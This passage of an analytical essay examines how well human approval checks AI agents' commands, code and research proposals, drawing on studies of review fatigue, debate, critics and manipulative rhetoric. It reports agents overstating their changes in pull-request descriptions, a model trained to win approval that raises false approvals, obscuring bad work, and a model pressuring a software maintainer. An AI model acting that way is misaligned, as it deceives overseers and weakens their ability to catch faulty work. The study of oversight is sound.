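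Plans arrive less often and describe the work in plain language, so users probably read them more carefully. But users may reject a sound plan because they want something different, and Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were bad. The 39% figure therefore shows that users push back on plans, but not whether they can tell good plans from bad ones.

Persuasion could also change more decisions about plans than about commands, because users are closer to indifference about plans. If better writing added 0.36 to the log-odds of approval, as editing did for the New Zealand economics papers, approval of plans would rise from 61% to 69%, and approval of commands only from 97% to 98%.

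### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

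An earlier version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, so the classifier did not get this result by blocking everything. The testers added almost nothing to it, since they refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

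Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline raises the log-odds of a false approval by about 1.4, far more than the gain from a better defence lawyer. Some of the decline may arise because people who click quickly get through more requests and so are more likely to reach 50. Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

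The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer whose own files were at risk might check the agent's work more closely. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

The dangerous command came with no special persuasion, so the study measures inattention. The doctors who followed wrong AI advice had considered it, whereas many of these testers probably did not read the command. Their error rate is therefore a baseline for measuring the effect of persuasion. When a reviewer already approves 95% of dangerous commands, a clever argument can raise that rate by at most five percentage points.

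Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's, because users chose which mode to use and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

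### Who reviews AI-written code

A pull request gives a reviewer more time and more to check, but often nobody records a review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had only AI reviewers, and people took part in reviewing the other 16%, usually alongside an AI reviewer.

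Projects still accepted most of this work. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) gives a merge rate of 71.5% for what appears to be the same set of pull requests. If so, projects merged more than half of them without any recorded human comment.

In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing similar shares of each (30.1% and 30.8%). But they reviewed only 5.7% of the AI-written ones without any AI involvement, compared with 16.5% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error.

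Some developers may have read the code without commenting, but they were not always independent reviewers. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the same account submitted and merged 78% of the accepted pull requests that agents wrote, compared with 58% of those that people wrote. A developer who asked an agent for a feature may check the result carefully, but has already decided that the feature is a good idea.

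Reviewers also seem to become more lenient with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. They approved 30.1% of pull requests in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones, a rise of 0.30 in log-odds. The rise was larger between the first tenth of reviews and the last, from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

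Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers would also comment less if their trust were justified, since they would find fewer problems. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which Yu and colleagues could not rule out because they had no measure of code quality.

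### What developers report about their own reviews

Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. If they could not verify part of a change in time, 43.9% of respondents said they would block an AI-written pull request until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

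The respondents also reported relying less on what the author supplied when the code was written by AI rather than by a human. The share who considered their own reasoning through the critical cases enough evidence rose from 28.5% for human-written code to 55.2% for AI-written code, while the share satisfied by tests fell from 41.0% to 23.8%. Among the activities that take up their time, they ranked reading the description lower and running the code higher.

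This is how a reviewer should resist a persuasive agent, but the survey records only what developers say they do. Some invitations went only to developers who had posted review comments, which leaves out those who approve without commenting. Developers who answered may also care more about review than those who did not.

Experiments have found less distrust than the survey suggests. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code with different labels. Disclosing that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, although some engineers may have missed the label. Nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves, and the label named a human author who had used AI as a tool. So distrust may be stronger when the reviewer has less experience with AI or when an agent works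 alone.

### When output doubles

Even a sceptical reviewer has limited time. In June 2025, a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers before and after the request. Output per active developer doubled and the total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing code grew by only half.

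| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers handled the extra work mainly by writing less about each change.

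Quality did not fall suddenly. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo faulty changes after they are merged, declined slightly. AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for, or the code may have been good enough to need less checking.

Counting reverts misses many kinds of failure, however. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and that becomes less likely if fewer people read the code. A security hole may stay hidden until an attacker finds it, and duplicated or confusing code causes trouble only when someone modifies it. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues estimated that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes corrected old faults or new ones, but developers were no more likely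 to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

By the same estimate, the number of reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, even though reverts did not increase as a share of all pull requests. The revert rate also doesn't measure how well reviewers tell good changes from bad, because that requires knowing how many bad changes they saw. Reverts could stay rare even if reviewers approved every faulty change, as long as agents submitted fewer of them.

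Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI output without understanding it is meaningless. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose audits in which developers explain selected work to independent examiners without AI help. If nobody can explain it, development of that work would stop. Such audits would test understanding directly, which approval records do not.

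### Whether the agent's description matters

An agent's description of its code could persuade a reviewer to accept weak work, but the studies so far show little about how often this happens. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared descriptions by five agents. Only OpenAI's Codex often used headings and lists, and it had the highest merge rate, at 83%. GitHub Copilot had the lowest, at 43%.

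Codex also made smaller changes, which are easier to accept. Its median pull request was merged or closed about a minute after it was opened, too quickly for the description to have changed many minds. The person who requested the change had probably either looked at it already or did not intend to.

*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects. Of the eight description elements it examined, stating what kind of feedback the developer wanted was the most consistently linked with merging. Such requests may help by directing the reviewer's attention, or developers who ask for specific feedback may also write better code.

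Descriptions that obviously overclaim do not seem to help agents get their code accepted. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 of 23,247 pull requests by agents. Projects accepted 28% of these, compared with 80% of the rest. The most common mismatch was a description that claimed changes the code did not contain.

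More than half of the mismatched pull requests came from Copilot, and projects accepted only 3% of those. Many may have failed because the agent had not finished the work. Projects accepted 63% of Codex's mismatched pull requests, compared with 87% of its other pull requests. The software that detected mismatches used crude signals, such as whether a description mentioned tests when no test files had changed. It missed almost half of the mismatches that human annotators found, so the study provides little evidence about subtle exaggeration.

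Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 people, mostly master's students, to choose between two AI-written fixes for each of four security flaws. Participants preferred fixes that made clear how they removed the flaw. The researchers then falsely told them that a person had written one of the two, and some switched to it. Both fixes in each pair had passed the relevant tests, so the experiment does not show that a clear explanation gets bad code accepted.

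Engineers in the Microsoft experiment rated code about 0.15 standard deviations higher when it was attributed to a senior engineer instead of a junior one. That is close to the gain from editing the economics papers, but it came from the author's status, not from a better argument. The engineers did not have to approve or reject the code, and the senior label did not change how many comments they left.

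The complexity of code may affect developers' decisions more than whether it is labelled as AI-written. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as human or AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Similarly, the trained model that misled student programmers wrote faulty programs that were harder to read. An agent may therefore get bad code approved by making it hard to check, without explicitly arguing for it.

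Many reviewers now use another model to help them understand complex changes. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. A second model could expose a misleading description, but a reviewer who reads only its summary is still relying on a model's account of the code.

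An agent can also try to influence reviewers by means other than its description of the work. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model put social pressure on the maintainer of a real software project. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

None of these studies showed reviewers the same code with descriptions that varied in persuasiveness, which would be needed to isolate the description's effect.

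### Approval without the agent's argument

An agent cannot talk an approver into a bad decision if the approver never sees its argument. Anthropic therefore shows its classifier the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's explanations. Otherwise the agent might claim, for example, that the user has already given implicit permission.

When Anthropic's engineers also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the output of its tools, it got worse at catching actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The test had only 52 real cases, and because the engineers added both kinds of text together, it is hard to tell how much the agent's explanations contributed to the decline. Without either, the classifier still missed 17% of the cases, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it identified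 the danger but interpreted something the user had said as giving more permission than it did.

Human reviewers could copy part of this design by running the code before reading the description. They would lose some useful information, since code shows what a change does better than why anyone wanted it. The method suits commands best, because a reviewer can judge many of them from the command itself and the user's instructions. It cannot work for plans, because removing the agent's argument would leave little to review.

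## Whether an opposing argument protects the reviewer

When a reviewer needs the argument for a proposal to understand it, an opponent can argue the other side instead of the argument being removed. Courts have long dealt with one-sided advocacy this way. Whether it works depends on what the opponent knows, how hard they look for problems, and how well they argue.

### Why opponents might bring out the truth

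*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models parties who can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose a company has run five trials of a drug, two of which found heart damage, and presents only the other three. A regulator who knows there were five trials will assume the missing two went badly, so hiding them gains the company nothing. A regulator who doesn't know may approve the drug. An opponent who has all the results would disclose the two bad trials, so the regulator can make the right decision without being suspicious or knowing what to ask for.

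An opposing argument protects the regulator only if, whenever the regulator is about to make a mistake, someone both wants to prevent it and has the evidence to do so. If only the drug company has the trial results, an opponent has nothing to disclose. If two rival companies sell drugs with the same side effect, neither may want to mention it. The regulator must also be able to understand the evidence and trust that it is real. AI models can prevent both by inventing evidence and writing arguments too long for anyone to check.

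Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would look for the evidence in the first place. In a simplified version of their model, a firm can expand a factory, close it or leave it alone. There can be two searches, one for evidence in favour of expansion and one for evidence in favour of closure. Each costs K and succeeds with probability x. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the firm leaves the factory alone. The firm can't observe how hard anyone searches, so it can base pay only on the decision.

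Suppose the firm hires one neutral investigator and pays a fee w if the evidence leads to either change. One search earns the fee with probability x. Two searches earn it with probability 2x(1 − x), because the investigator gets nothing if both succeed. The second search is worth its cost only if

w × [2x(1 − x) − x] ≥ K, or w ≥ K / [x(1 − 2x)]

If x is 0.3, the fee has to be at least 8.3K, and at that fee the investigator earns 3.5K on average for work that costs 2K. If x is 0.5 or more, no fee is high enough, because the second search is at least as likely to cancel the first search's finding as to make up for its failure.

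Two advocates, one for expansion and one for closure, don't face this conflict. Each earns a fee only if their side wins, which happens with probability x(1 − x) when both search. A fee of K / [x(1 − x)] is enough to make each search, and together they earn only 2K on average.

Advocates lose this advantage if the firm can pay for each piece of evidence directly, or if the investigator cares enough about the right answer to keep looking. Advocates also have reason to hide damaging evidence they find, so the other side must be able to find it too. Philadelphia's appointed lawyers earned nothing extra for preparing murder cases thoroughly, so they had little reason to look for evidence.

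A laboratory experiment supports the condition that an opponent has to know something about the facts. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek, 2000) compared disputes in which the parties questioned each other with disputes in which the judge asked the questions. Questioning by the judge was better at uncovering hidden facts when only one party knew them, but questioning by the parties was better when the other party had some clue to them.

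### From courts to AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

Suppose one model claims that a 50-page calculation is correct, and the other says a particular page contains a mistake. They argue about that page, then about one line on it, and the judge has to check only that line. In theory, if both models argue perfectly, a judge can settle much harder problems this way than by checking a complete solution. Debate lets the judge settle problems in the complexity class PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger than NP, the class the judge could settle by checking solutions.

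An opposing argument doesn't protect the reviewer if the mistake is hard to find. A model could give an argument with hundreds of plausible steps, one of them wrong, and its opponent might know that the conclusion is false without being able to identify the wrong step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and later versions of debate try to prevent it.

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models argued about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. When the researchers selected the debaters' most persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate, which suggests that skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one.

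That result is encouraging, but the debaters could quote the story and the software showed the judge which quotations were genuine, so the experiment met the condition that nobody can fake the evidence. Debate also gave judges information about a story they couldn't read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy in such experiments shrinks when judges can read the text themselves.

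A lone advocate can exploit the judge's ignorance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with human advocates, in which many of the judges' mistakes happened because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same text can point the judge to that evidence.

### Debate compared with a single advocate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten subjects in science and technology, including supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People with no special knowledge chose the statement they believed, saw Claude Opus 4.5 argue for both statements or for only one, and chose again. Those who saw only one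 side could ask questions.

| Measure | Debate (92 people) | Single advocate (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58 out of 100 | 57 out of 100 |
| Average confidence after | 68 out of 100 | 73 out of 100 |

The single advocate changed more minds than the debate did, but about equally often toward right and wrong answers. It also raised people's confidence more, without making them more accurate. Debate raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.66 and rarely led anyone to abandon one.

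The two groups started at different levels of accuracy, which makes the comparison less clear. People in the debate group were right less than half the time at first, so even random changes of mind would have raised their accuracy. By a rough calculation, the change in accuracy differed between the groups by 19 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17. Their final accuracy differed by only 9 points, with a margin of error of 15. The evidence that debate beats a single advocate is therefore weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them.

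Among people who began with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after the debate, but most still chose the false statement.

The single advocate argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would with a model that is usually right. The results of the quiz with paid persuaders suggest that a single advocate improves decisions overall if it is right more than about 56% of the time. But it still makes decisions worse in the cases where the model is wrong, which are the cases human approval is meant to catch.

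Most AI judges showed no clear gain from debate. When Carro and colleagues gave them no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, four other commercial models showed no statistically significant change, and Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The commercial models probably already had most of the facts, so debate could add little. People gained more from debate, but the commercial models still ended up far more accurate, at between 79% and 96%.

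### When one side uses manipulative rhetoric

In Carro and colleagues' debates, the same model argued both sides under the same rules. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side an advantage in style. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom most readers suspected. Both debaters had access to the same story, and neither could invent facts.

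The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments with one of four techniques: anchoring the judge to facts from the opening, using a logical fallacy, adding professional-sounding jargon, or writing at greater length. The evidence stayed the same, except that the longer version included an extra supporting reason. Each of 369 people read one debate without seeing the original story, then chose a culprit and earned a bonus if they were correct.

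Liu and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

logit P(first speaker wins) = α + βX

where X is 1 if the first speaker used a manipulation, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 if neither did. The estimate of β was 0.37, almost the same as the effect of editing on the economics papers. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a margin of error of about six points. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

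Manipulation may have helped only the second speaker, which the average would not show. When neither speaker used a manipulative technique, people chose the first speaker's suspect 71% of the time. The figure was 67% when the first speaker used one and 50% when the second speaker did. But only 72 people judged the debates without manipulation, which is too few to be sure.

The researchers also tested each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if it moved at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and moved none the other way. The measured effect is therefore probably larger than an average attempt at manipulation would produce. But nobody trained the debaters on people's verdicts or tailored the arguments to individual readers, and doing either could make manipulation stronger.

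People were poor at noticing the manipulation. They reported biased arguments in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the others, and only 30% correctly identified which side was manipulating them. Those who did were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% for everyone else), but they were no more accurate. Distrusting manipulative rhetoric doesn't help when the manipulative side is right, as it was in half of these debates.

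Self-reported experience with debates or detective puzzles gave no protection either. Trained adjudicators might do better, though anchoring also works on real judges.

Liu and colleagues report a large advantage for speaking first. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder. Swapping the order within each story would separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories.

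### How both results can hold

Carro and colleagues measured whether a debate between evenly matched sides moves people towards the truth, while Liu and colleagues measured what happens when one side becomes better at rhetoric. When both sides are equally persuasive, their effects roughly cancel out, leaving whatever advantage comes from arguing for the truth. That advantage was small in Carro and colleagues' debates, where 57.6% of people ended up with the right answer, which is 0.31 in log-odds above an even chance.

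If manipulation had the same effect there as in the detective stories, accuracy would fall to about 49%, no better than guessing, when only the wrong side used it, and rise to about 66% when only the right side did. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that even a moderate difference in rhetorical skill can cancel the benefit of debate, so the critic needs to argue about as well as the model that wrote the proposal.

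The two experiments also gave people different kinds of help. Someone who had never heard of Concorde could learn from one debater that it carried passengers from 1976. The debaters in the detective experiment worked from the same facts and mostly disagreed about how to interpret them. Even without any manipulation, people identified the culprit only 51% of the time. Liu and colleagues did not ask for a verdict before the debate, so the debates may have helped a little, but they did not make the culprit obvious.

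The experiments give mixed evidence on whether people's confidence is a useful guide to their accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who had seen a debate were right 61% of the time overall, while those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time. In the detective study, the most confident people were right less than half the time. Accepting only confident approvals could therefore help with some tasks and not others.

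### When a critic helps

A full debate may be unnecessary if a single objection provides most of the protection. Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Unlike the advocates in most earlier experiments, the proposer never had to defend an answer it believed was wrong.

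They measured the judge's performance with an F1 score, calculated separately for right and wrong solutions and then averaged:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For right solutions, TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of right ones it rejects. For wrong solutions, TP is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, FP the number of right ones it rejects, and FN the number of wrong ones it accepts. A judge that approves everything when half the solutions are wrong gets an average score of only 0.33, though its accuracy is 50%.

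Adding a critic improved the judge's score in three of five combinations of models, by between 7 and 16 points on a 100-point scale, and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three that improved, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones it rejected barely changed, which is the kind of improvement needed for sign-off.

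The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the successful combinations, judges usually worked through the problem themselves. In the other two, they checked less once they had a critic and tended to summarise what the two sides had claimed. One judge, for example, did some checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in 31% with one.

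Elasky and colleagues could not tell which condition mattered more, because both were unmet in the same two combinations. The pattern is a plausible explanation, but five combinations are too few to establish it as a rule. The drop in checking is still a warning, because human reviewers may also check less when a critic is present. At the software company that doubled its output, people commented on a smaller share of changes as AI reviews spread.

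Later rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the successful combinations, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A second proposer, tested only on the programming problems, did not help as much as a critic, so the improvement there did not come simply from more text or computing power. For a reviewer with ten minutes, one independent critique may be as useful as a long exchange, and it is much quicker to read.

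A judge can check the answers to these tasks, such as whether a program fails on a particular input, but an objection to a research plan may be impossible to check without doing the research. The reviewer then has to choose between two arguments, and the critic's rhetoric matters more.

Two models could also work together to resolve their disagreement instead of competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this improved the weakest AI judge's results by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but made two stronger judges' results about 3% worse. A weak judge may find an agreed answer easier to follow, while a stronger one can learn from the disagreement. If the two models agree on the same mistake, however, the judge sees no sign of it.

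### Panels of reviewers

Another option is to ask several people to judge the same debate. Carro and colleagues grouped their participants into three-person panels after the experiment and took the majority's answer as the panel's. The panels' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Giving more weight to confident members produced a similar rise, from 46% to 65%.

Most of this gain came from the debate, since voting only amplifies whatever tendency the members already have. If each member has a probability p of being right and they make mistakes independently, the chance that a majority of three is right is

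p²(3 − 2p)

If three reviewers are each right 58% of the time, their majority vote is right about 62% of the time. If each is right only 41% of the time, the majority vote is right about 37% of the time, which is worse than one reviewer alone. A manipulation that misleads most reviewers would therefore mislead panels even more often. This calculation also overstates the benefit of voting when panel members share the same weaknesses.

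Discussion, like the single advocate, made people more confident but not more accurate. In a separate group, people read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes with one to three others. Their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

AI panels sometimes did worse after discussion. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, largely because members with the right answer switched to the others' answer. Panels of seven that mixed different models improved from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels were also told to imitate people from different backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. For human panels, recording each person's verdict before any discussion is safer.

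### Whether AI could replace the human judge

If people are easy to persuade, developers could let an AI judge decide instead. This is most plausible where the judge can check the answer or already knows the facts. Research proposals are a harder case, because nobody knows when they are reviewed which ones will succeed.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them. The test used 92 pairs of these proposals in which one researcher had confidently rated one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

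Even the 60% could be mostly luck. The test included 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, we would expect the highest score to be about 60%. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence of real ability. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best on general tests of AI agents.

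Baig and colleagues found two weaknesses in the models' judgments. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5's judgments matched the researchers' on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions and, by implication, on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but reviewers often have to choose between several plans for the same problem.

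The comparison makes the human researchers look better than they would on typical pairs, because Baig and colleagues deliberately selected pairs on which people were likely to agree. Before discussion or selection, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement across all judgments was 49%, so discussion alone did not produce agreement. It reached 68% for judgments in which researchers were strongly confident after discussion.

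Researchers can also agree and still be wrong, because they may share a liking for fashionable methods. A model that disagreed with them could occasionally have better judgment, but we would have to carry out the proposals to find out. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that the models had no web search and did little written reasoning. More time might improve the judgments of both the researchers and the models.

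## Will human sign-off weaken as models argue better?

Human sign-off will probably become a weaker check on plans, code and research proposals as models argue better. Fewer bad proposals may still get through, because better models also make fewer mistakes. The net effect depends on how far argument can shift a decision and what kind of mistakes remain.

### How much persuasion adds

The table puts the main effects of advocacy on one scale, with reviewer fatigue at the end for comparison. Some figures measure persuasion alone, while others also include the effects of bargaining, legal research or changes to the work under review.

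| Comparison | Log-odds | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Texas defence lawyer one SD better | 0.10 | Mixture, mostly dealings with prosecutors |
| Patent attorney firm one SD better | 0.5 to 0.6 | Mixture of drafting, advice and argument |
| Edited instead of original economics papers | 0.36 | Persuasion (wording only) |
| Sympathetic instead of criminal motive in the forged visa case | 0.66 | Persuasion (facts about the client) |
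| Reasons added to an AI's wrong drug recommendation | 0.20 | Persuasion |
| Manipulative rhetoric on one side of an AI debate | 0.37 | Persuasion |
| Claude instead of a person arguing for a wrong quiz answer | 0.46 | Persuasion |
| Model trained to win approval, effect on false approvals | 0.78 to 0.99 | Mixture of argument and harder-to-check work |
| Dangerous command shown late instead of early in a session | 1.4 | Fatigue, not persuasion |

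The rows don't form a ranking, because the gap in skill differs from row to row. The Texas lawyers Mikdash and colleagues compared were one standard deviation apart, whereas the judges in the visa case read about two entirely different motives. Most of the people who judged AI arguments were students or members of the public, and experienced adjudicators may be harder to persuade.

In studies that isolated the effect of persuasion, it shifted decisions by 0.2 to 0.7 in log-odds. A shift of 0.4 would raise a false approval rate of 30% to 39%, which would make human approval a weaker check but not a useless one. But several of these figures come from studies of human advocates, and an AI model has advantages that they lack.

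### What sets an AI advocate apart

Judges and examiners learned when to be suspicious by dealing with human advocates, whose skill varies within limits. AI models have passed those limits in at least written conversation, where they changed opinions more than champion debaters did. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that persuasiveness is built into general-purpose models and isn't necessarily connected to whether their output is reliable. The evidence for the claim about reliability is stronger than the evidence that persuasiveness is built in. Telling one leading model to rely on facts nearly halved its effect on opinion, so developers and users have some control over how persuasive a model is.

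Another advantage for a model is that it can learn in training from far more verdicts than any lawyer will ever see, though most come from an automated judge rather than a person.

An AI model also has no opponent by default. Courts give each side a chance to answer the other, and many American states pay an office to argue against electricity companies. When a coding agent asks for approval, nobody argues against it unless the developer has set up a critic.

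The last difference is volume. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on careful review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items to review, L the time each one needs and C the time reviewers have. Someone with ten hours a week can spend half an hour on each of 20 proposals. If 60 arrive, each gets ten minutes, or 40 get no review at all.

Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints in which researchers who adopted LLMs increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. In December 2025, the Japanese patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. Having less time per item affects reviewers' decisions. American patent examiners who get fewer hours per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less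 valid on average.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the workload keeps compounding. At 30% growth a year, doubling the reviewers' hours postpones the overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. Naito has not fitted the model to real institutions, though, and no workload grows at 30% forever. AI tools could also make reviewers faster every year, and then the overload would come only if submissions grew faster than the reviewers' speed. The argument applies best where anyone can submit, as with patents and papers. It applies less well to hospitals, where the caseload limits how many AI diagnoses doctors have to check.

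### A weaker check with better results

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, shows how a check can weaken while results improve. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of each proposal that we can express as a number. For bad proposals, the impressions follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with an average of 0 and an SD of 1. For good proposals, they follow N(2,1). The reviewer approves anything above 1, so the false approval rate is

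1 − Φ(1) = 15.9%

where Φ(z) is the share of N(0,1) that lies below z. The reviewer also approves 84.1% of the good proposals.

Now suppose that better argument makes bad proposals look better by 0.5 and leaves good ones unchanged. The false approval rate becomes

1 − Φ(1 − 0.5) = 30.9%

That is a rise of 0.86 in log-odds, about as large as the rise in the experiments that trained a model to win approval. Discrimination has also fallen, because the two averages are now 1.5 apart instead of 2. The reviewer could get the false approval rate back to 15.9% by raising the threshold to 1.5, but would then approve only 69.1% of the good proposals.

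A model that argues better will probably also make fewer mistakes. If the share of proposals that are bad falls from 10% to 2%, the share that are bad and still get approved falls from 1.6% to 0.6%, even though the reviewer catches a smaller fraction of the bad ones.

| Scenario | False approval rate | Bad proposals, share of total | Approved bad proposals, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15.9% | 10% | 1.6% |
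| Bad proposals look better | 30.9% | 10% | 3.1% |
| Bad proposals look better and are rarer | 30.9% | 2% | 0.6% |
| The same, but the reviewer lowers the threshold to 0 | 69.1% | 2% | 1.4% |

These numbers are illustrative. With a false approval rate of 30.9%, the share of bad proposals has to fall by roughly half, to below 5.1%, before the gain in accuracy outweighs the weaker check.

### When fewer errors are not enough

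The last row of the table shows how the rarity of bad proposals can undo much of the gain. A reviewer who almost never sees a bad proposal has good reason to become more lenient, since being strict now mostly means rejecting good ones. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises the approval rate for good proposals from 84% to 98%, but more than doubles the number of bad ones approved.

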